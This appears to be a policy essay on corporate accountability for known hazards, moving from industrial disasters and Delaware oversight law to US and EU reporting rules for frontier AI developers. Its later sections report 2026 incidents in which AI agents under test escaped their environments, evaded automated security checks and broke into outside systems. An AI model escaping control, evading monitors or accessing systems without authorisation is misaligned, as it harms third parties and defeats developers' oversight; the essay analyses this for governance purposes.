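The Bhopal sentences were short because India's Supreme Court had reduced the charge in 1996 from culpable homicide to causing death by negligence, which lowered the maximum sentence from ten years to two. Warren Anderson, the chairman of the American parent company, never stood trial. More than 500,000 people received compensation, so the settlement came to less than $1,000 each before interest.

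BP's largest OSHA penalty at Texas City was for repairs it had not finished after the explosion. The company agreed in 2005 to correct the hazards that OSHA had found. Inspectors returned in 2009 and concluded that it had not done everything it promised. In 2010 BP agreed to pay $50.6 million for this, slightly more than its criminal fine for the explosion.

The TEPCO cases show that holding executives to account depends heavily on what they could have done. In the criminal case, the Tokyo District Court acquitted the executives. It reasoned that the only sure way to prevent the accident was to stop the reactors until the defences were ready, and that the tsunami estimate wasn't reliable enough to oblige them to do that. Appeal courts upheld the acquittals.

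In a separate civil case, which shareholders brought on the company's behalf, the judges considered a cheaper measure: making the buildings and the rooms with vital equipment watertight. They found that TEPCO could have done this in time and that it would probably have prevented the worst of the accident, and they awarded damages. The Tokyo High Court reversed the award in June 2025 because it didn't think the forecast behind the 2008 estimate gave the executives sufficient reason to act urgently. Courts therefore disagreed about whether the estimate was a warning or needed more work.

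### Why companies pay more often than individuals are convicted

Knowledge in a large company is usually divided. An inspector may know about a faulty valve, an instrument technician about a faulty alarm, and the finance director about a cut to the maintenance budget. Some American courts let prosecutors attribute employees' combined knowledge to the company, as an appeals court did in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). But prosecutors can't convict the finance director based on what the technician knew.

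A company also has more reason to plead guilty than its managers do. It can't go to prison, and a plea ends the uncertainty for its shareholders. Managers who plead guilty may lose their freedom and their careers, so they are more likely to fight the charges. Prosecutors with limited time may prefer a certain fine to a trial they could lose.

Punishing the company rather than individual managers can be fair, because a manager at the end of a long chain of budget cuts may deserve only a small share of the blame. But it also weakens deterrence. BP's $50 million criminal fine was less than three weeks of the refinery's 2004 profit, and shareholders paid it, not the people who had made the decisions.

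Prosecutors are more likely to win a conviction when one person both knew about a hazard and had the authority to fix it. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in 2010. Don Blankenship, the chief executive of the mine's owner, had received daily reports of safety violations. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to break mine safety rules but acquitted him of the more serious charges. He served a year in prison.

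American food and drug law can hold executives liable for violations they had the authority to prevent, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the executives knew about them. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors had found rats in a supermarket chain's warehouse and written to the company's president. He delegated the matter, and they found rats there again. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and $250 fine because he had the power to prevent or correct the violation, but it allowed a defence for executives who were powerless to do so. A similar rule for chemical plants would make executives ask whether somebody had repaired the valve, but it could also punish someone who had reasonably relied on a competent deputy.

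### What directors must do about warnings

Directors of American companies have a separate duty to the company itself. Many large companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the courts require directors to try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, and not to ignore the warnings it produces. If they fail, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people in 2015. Managers had received test results showing listeria in its factories. According to the shareholders, the board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report such results. The company argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers had discussed operations with the board.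 Delaware's Supreme Court held that these steps weren't enough, because food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream.

In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two 737 MAX crashes within five months killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no regular process for monitoring aircraft safety, and that after the first crash it treated the matter mainly as a publicity problem and accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe. The first crash was a warning that the board should have investigated. The judge let the claim proceed, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

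Both courts assumed that the shareholders' allegations were true and decided only that the case could continue, so neither ruling established that the directors had broken their duty. The duty is also narrow, because shareholders have to show bad faith, not just poor judgement. A board that reads the finding about the relief valve, discusses it and foolishly agrees to wait is much safer legally than one that never asks about relief valves.

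OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so the duty of oversight applies to their directors. By analogy with Blue Bell and Boeing, a board with no regular way of hearing about dangerous model behaviour would be in a weak legal position after an accident. In 2023 a Delaware court extended the duty to senior managers within their own areas, so it could cover an AI developer's head of safety.

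### When a written finding becomes evidence

A company that looks for hazards and writes them down creates evidence that it knew about them. In 2025, OSHA's maximum fine was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful one. An employer acts wilfully if it knowingly disregards the law or is plainly indifferent to safety. The company's own record of a hazard could therefore help to raise the maximum fine tenfold.

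Suppose a plant has a 5% chance of an accident that would cost it $10 million if nobody had recorded the hazard, and $30 million if somebody had. Without an audit, its expected loss is $500,000. If it does an audit and its repairs cut the chance to 0.5%, the expected loss falls to $150,000. But if the repairs only halve the chance, the expected loss rises to $750,000. An audit here reduces the expected loss only if the plant then removes more than two-thirds of the risk. Written findings are mainly a legal risk for companies that don't act on them, which is a reason to repair the hazards but can also persuade a badly run company to stop looking for them.

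Courts limit this incentive. A company can be liable for hazards it should have found, so avoiding audits isn't a reliable defence. In American federal courts, claimants generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent, but this rule doesn't cover an earlier report that recommended the repair.

### Putting a lawyer in charge of the report

Companies often try to keep a report secret by having their lawyers commission it. American law protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers when the purpose is legal advice, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts. If the inspector tells the company's lawyer that the valve stuck, he may not have to reveal their conversation, but he still has to answer truthfully if someone asks him in court whether the valve stuck.

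This protection encourages candour, since people are more likely to tell a lawyer the truth when they expect it to stay private. But the methods companies use to preserve it can hinder repairs. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to computer break-ins for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a final report or to leave out recommendations, and restricted who could read the findings. The engineers who had to fix the weakness might then never get a clear account of it.

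The District of Columbia is suing Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, alleging that it harmed young users. In October 2025 a judge there ruled that Meta couldn't keep certain communications with its lawyers secret, because courts don't protect legal advice that a client uses to further a crime or fraud. She found evidence that the lawyers had advised Meta's researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers so as to reduce the company's liability.

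Meta disagreed, saying that the communications were ordinary legal advice and that nobody had deleted any research findings. The judge was ruling on access to documents, which requires much less proof than deciding the case itself. A lawyer can also reasonably tell a researcher not to claim more than the data supports. The test should be whether the advice makes the finding more accurate or only harder to use against the company.

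### Rewards for reporting oneself

Regulators can make companies less afraid of written findings by being more lenient with those that report and repair their own violations. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) audit policy, in its current form since 2000, a company can avoid the part of a fine that reflects how serious the violation was. It has to find the violation voluntarily, disclose it within 21 days, correct it (normally within 60 days), and prevent it from happening again. Violations that caused serious harm don't qualify. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule, so that companies don't profit from postponing repairs.

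OSHA's policy, also from 2000, is more modest. Inspectors won't routinely ask for a company's voluntary self-audits at the start of an inspection. If the company found a violation itself and corrected it before the inspection or any related accident, OSHA normally won't issue a citation. If the repair is still under way, OSHA may treat the audit as a sign of good faith and not as proof of a wilful violation. The policy covers only audits that the law doesn't require, so it excludes the audit of hazardous chemical processes that the law requires every three years.

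The evidence on the EPA's policy is mixed but fairly encouraging. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities which reported themselves later had better compliance and environmental performance. However, companies chose whether to report, and better-run ones may have been more willing to. An earlier study by the same researchers found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, which suggests that leniency works best when companies also expect to be checked.

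Companies may mostly disclose minor problems. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies reported themselves with those that the EPA found. The self-reported ones were typically smaller and often concerned paperwork. The policy could still be useful, but the number of disclosures is weak evidence of whether it gets dangerous valves repaired. There seems to be no comparable study of OSHA's policy.

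### The law for AI developers

Four laws now cover much of what a frontier developer must report about dangerous behaviour in its models.

| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Annual independent audit | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
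| California's SB 53 | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours | Yes, from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft, and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office.

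The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Only the state attorney general can sue for fines under the bill.

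A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to write a vague one. "We will pause if two of 100 tests fail" is easier to enforce than "we will take appropriate steps". However, the state exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so a developer has less reason to fear that a candid report will immediately reach competitors or people who want to sue.

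New York's version has nearly the same duties but a shorter deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. Large developers must also register with the state every two years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, giving the Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

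Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required similar annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

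Legislators weakened the fines too. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its two maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The main duties in the three state laws apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer with revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Only the European fine, which at 3% of turnover would be $600 million for that developer, is large enough to be comparable to the cost of delaying a release.

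### What counts as an incident

California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most near misses. It covers theft of a model or loss of control over it only if somebody dies or is injured, and it covers harm that has resulted from a catastrophic risk. Legislators narrowed some of these categories to require harm. New York uses the same definition.

The break-in at Hugging Face didn't kill or injure anyone, so it probably falls outside those categories. Another category, which doesn't require harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring or controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's tests measured hacking, and independent investigators found that the agents had evaded automated security checks, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals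 could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports. The attorney general could argue that this was reportable, and OpenAI could reply that evading a security check isn't necessarily deception or that the catastrophic risk was no higher.

It would be clearer to require reports of any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, whatever the damage. Chemical plants, for example, learn from relief valves that stick during bench tests, even when no tank has burst.

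### Models that never leave the company

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI had never released. The Next Web argues that Article 55 may therefore not apply to the model, because its duties begin when a developer places a model on the European market.

Kwon and Casper (2026) read the EU AI Act more broadly in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Under Recital 97, an explanatory passage, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. The Act could therefore cover a model that OpenAI's staff use every day in Europe to write code. They also think the exemption for scientific research is too narrow to include using AI to speed up commercial development.

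The recital has an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights, but also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Another provision exempts research and testing before a system enters service, which gives OpenAI a better argument because its agents escaped during tests. No court has settled the question.

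The American state laws explicitly mention internal use. Their incident reports can cover models that the public never sees, and large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, but one in New York needs the state's agreement.

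Kwon and Casper identify several weaknesses in these rules. Developers must review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither California nor New York defines that word. A model that passes a review in January could receive new training and tools every week and be much more capable by March, even if no single change seems large enough to report. The states also have no independent way to check the summaries they receive, which leave out the underlying test results. New York's register identifies the developers but not the models they use internally.

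Illinois could close part of this gap from 2028. The frameworks it will require must cover risks from internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so an auditor checking compliance should have to look at unreleased models too. But if a framework contains only vague promises about those models, a developer could keep the promises and pass the audit while a serious hazard remained.

### A reporting duty depends on finding the incident

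California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never looks for incidents never faces the deadline. According to Casar, an intrusion by one of Anthropic's models in April 2026 went undetected for roughly three months. Even a 72-hour rule would have produced no report in that time.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined how often organisations detect their own AI failures. It drew on 1,365 records in a public database of AI incidents, keeping 480 from 2020 to 2026 after removing cases such as scams and deliberate misuse. The organisation's own monitoring had detected only 24 of these (5%). The other 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases.

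The 5% figure may understate the share of AI failures that companies detect themselves, because a company that finds and repairs a fault quietly may never appear in a public database. If companies had privately caught another 1,000 comparable incidents, the true share would be about 69%, but nobody knows the real number. The sample also covers many kinds of AI failure, so it is weak evidence about the few companies that train the most capable models.

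The study's other main result needs even more caution. Mumtaz and colleagues classed 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly complying with the EU's monitoring rule, against 5.3% of the rest. Their computer coding used the way an incident was detected as one of two signs of compliance, so the method itself created some of the difference. The other sign was keywords in public reports, which can't reveal monitoring that nobody wrote about. They acknowledge that 24 is a small sample and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general.

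The 5% still usefully describes incidents that become public, because it shows how often outsiders expose them. A law that relies on self-reporting should therefore also require developers to look for incidents, for example by keeping network logs of every hacking test and having someone outside the test team read them.

### Official action after the 2026 incidents

State officials acted first. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, 15 states told it to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent it a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. In Congress, Representative Casar gave Anthropic until 15 September to answer questions, though an individual member can't normally compel a company to respond. Among other things, he asked when its staff must escalate an incident to company leaders and report it to the government.

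On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state alleges OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored obvious signs that its agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give full details and answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. No court has ruled on these allegations.

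The case raises the same issues as the rusty valve. OpenAI's own report shows that some staff had seen warning signs in May and June, when the company could already have paused the tests. Bonta, quoted in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI might answer that nobody who understood the May warning was in charge of the July tests, but that would help an individual manager more than it would help the company.

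OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found, and points to its published reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with the attorney general, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The first argument may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it also makes the harm look more foreseeable. The reports, safeguards and cooperation are a good reason for leniency. If candid reports mainly help the people suing a developer, other developers may publish less. A penalty discount like the EPA's, for developers that disclose early and repair on time, would reduce that risk, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act includes one.

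According to press accounts, the suit claims unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which depends on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total would be only $200,000, but a court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people a misleading statement reached. The state also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the challenged practices.

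A court order to secure and monitor the test environments would probably matter more than the penalties. OpenAI can postpone a repair it has promised only to itself, but it could be held in contempt of court for missing a judge's deadline.
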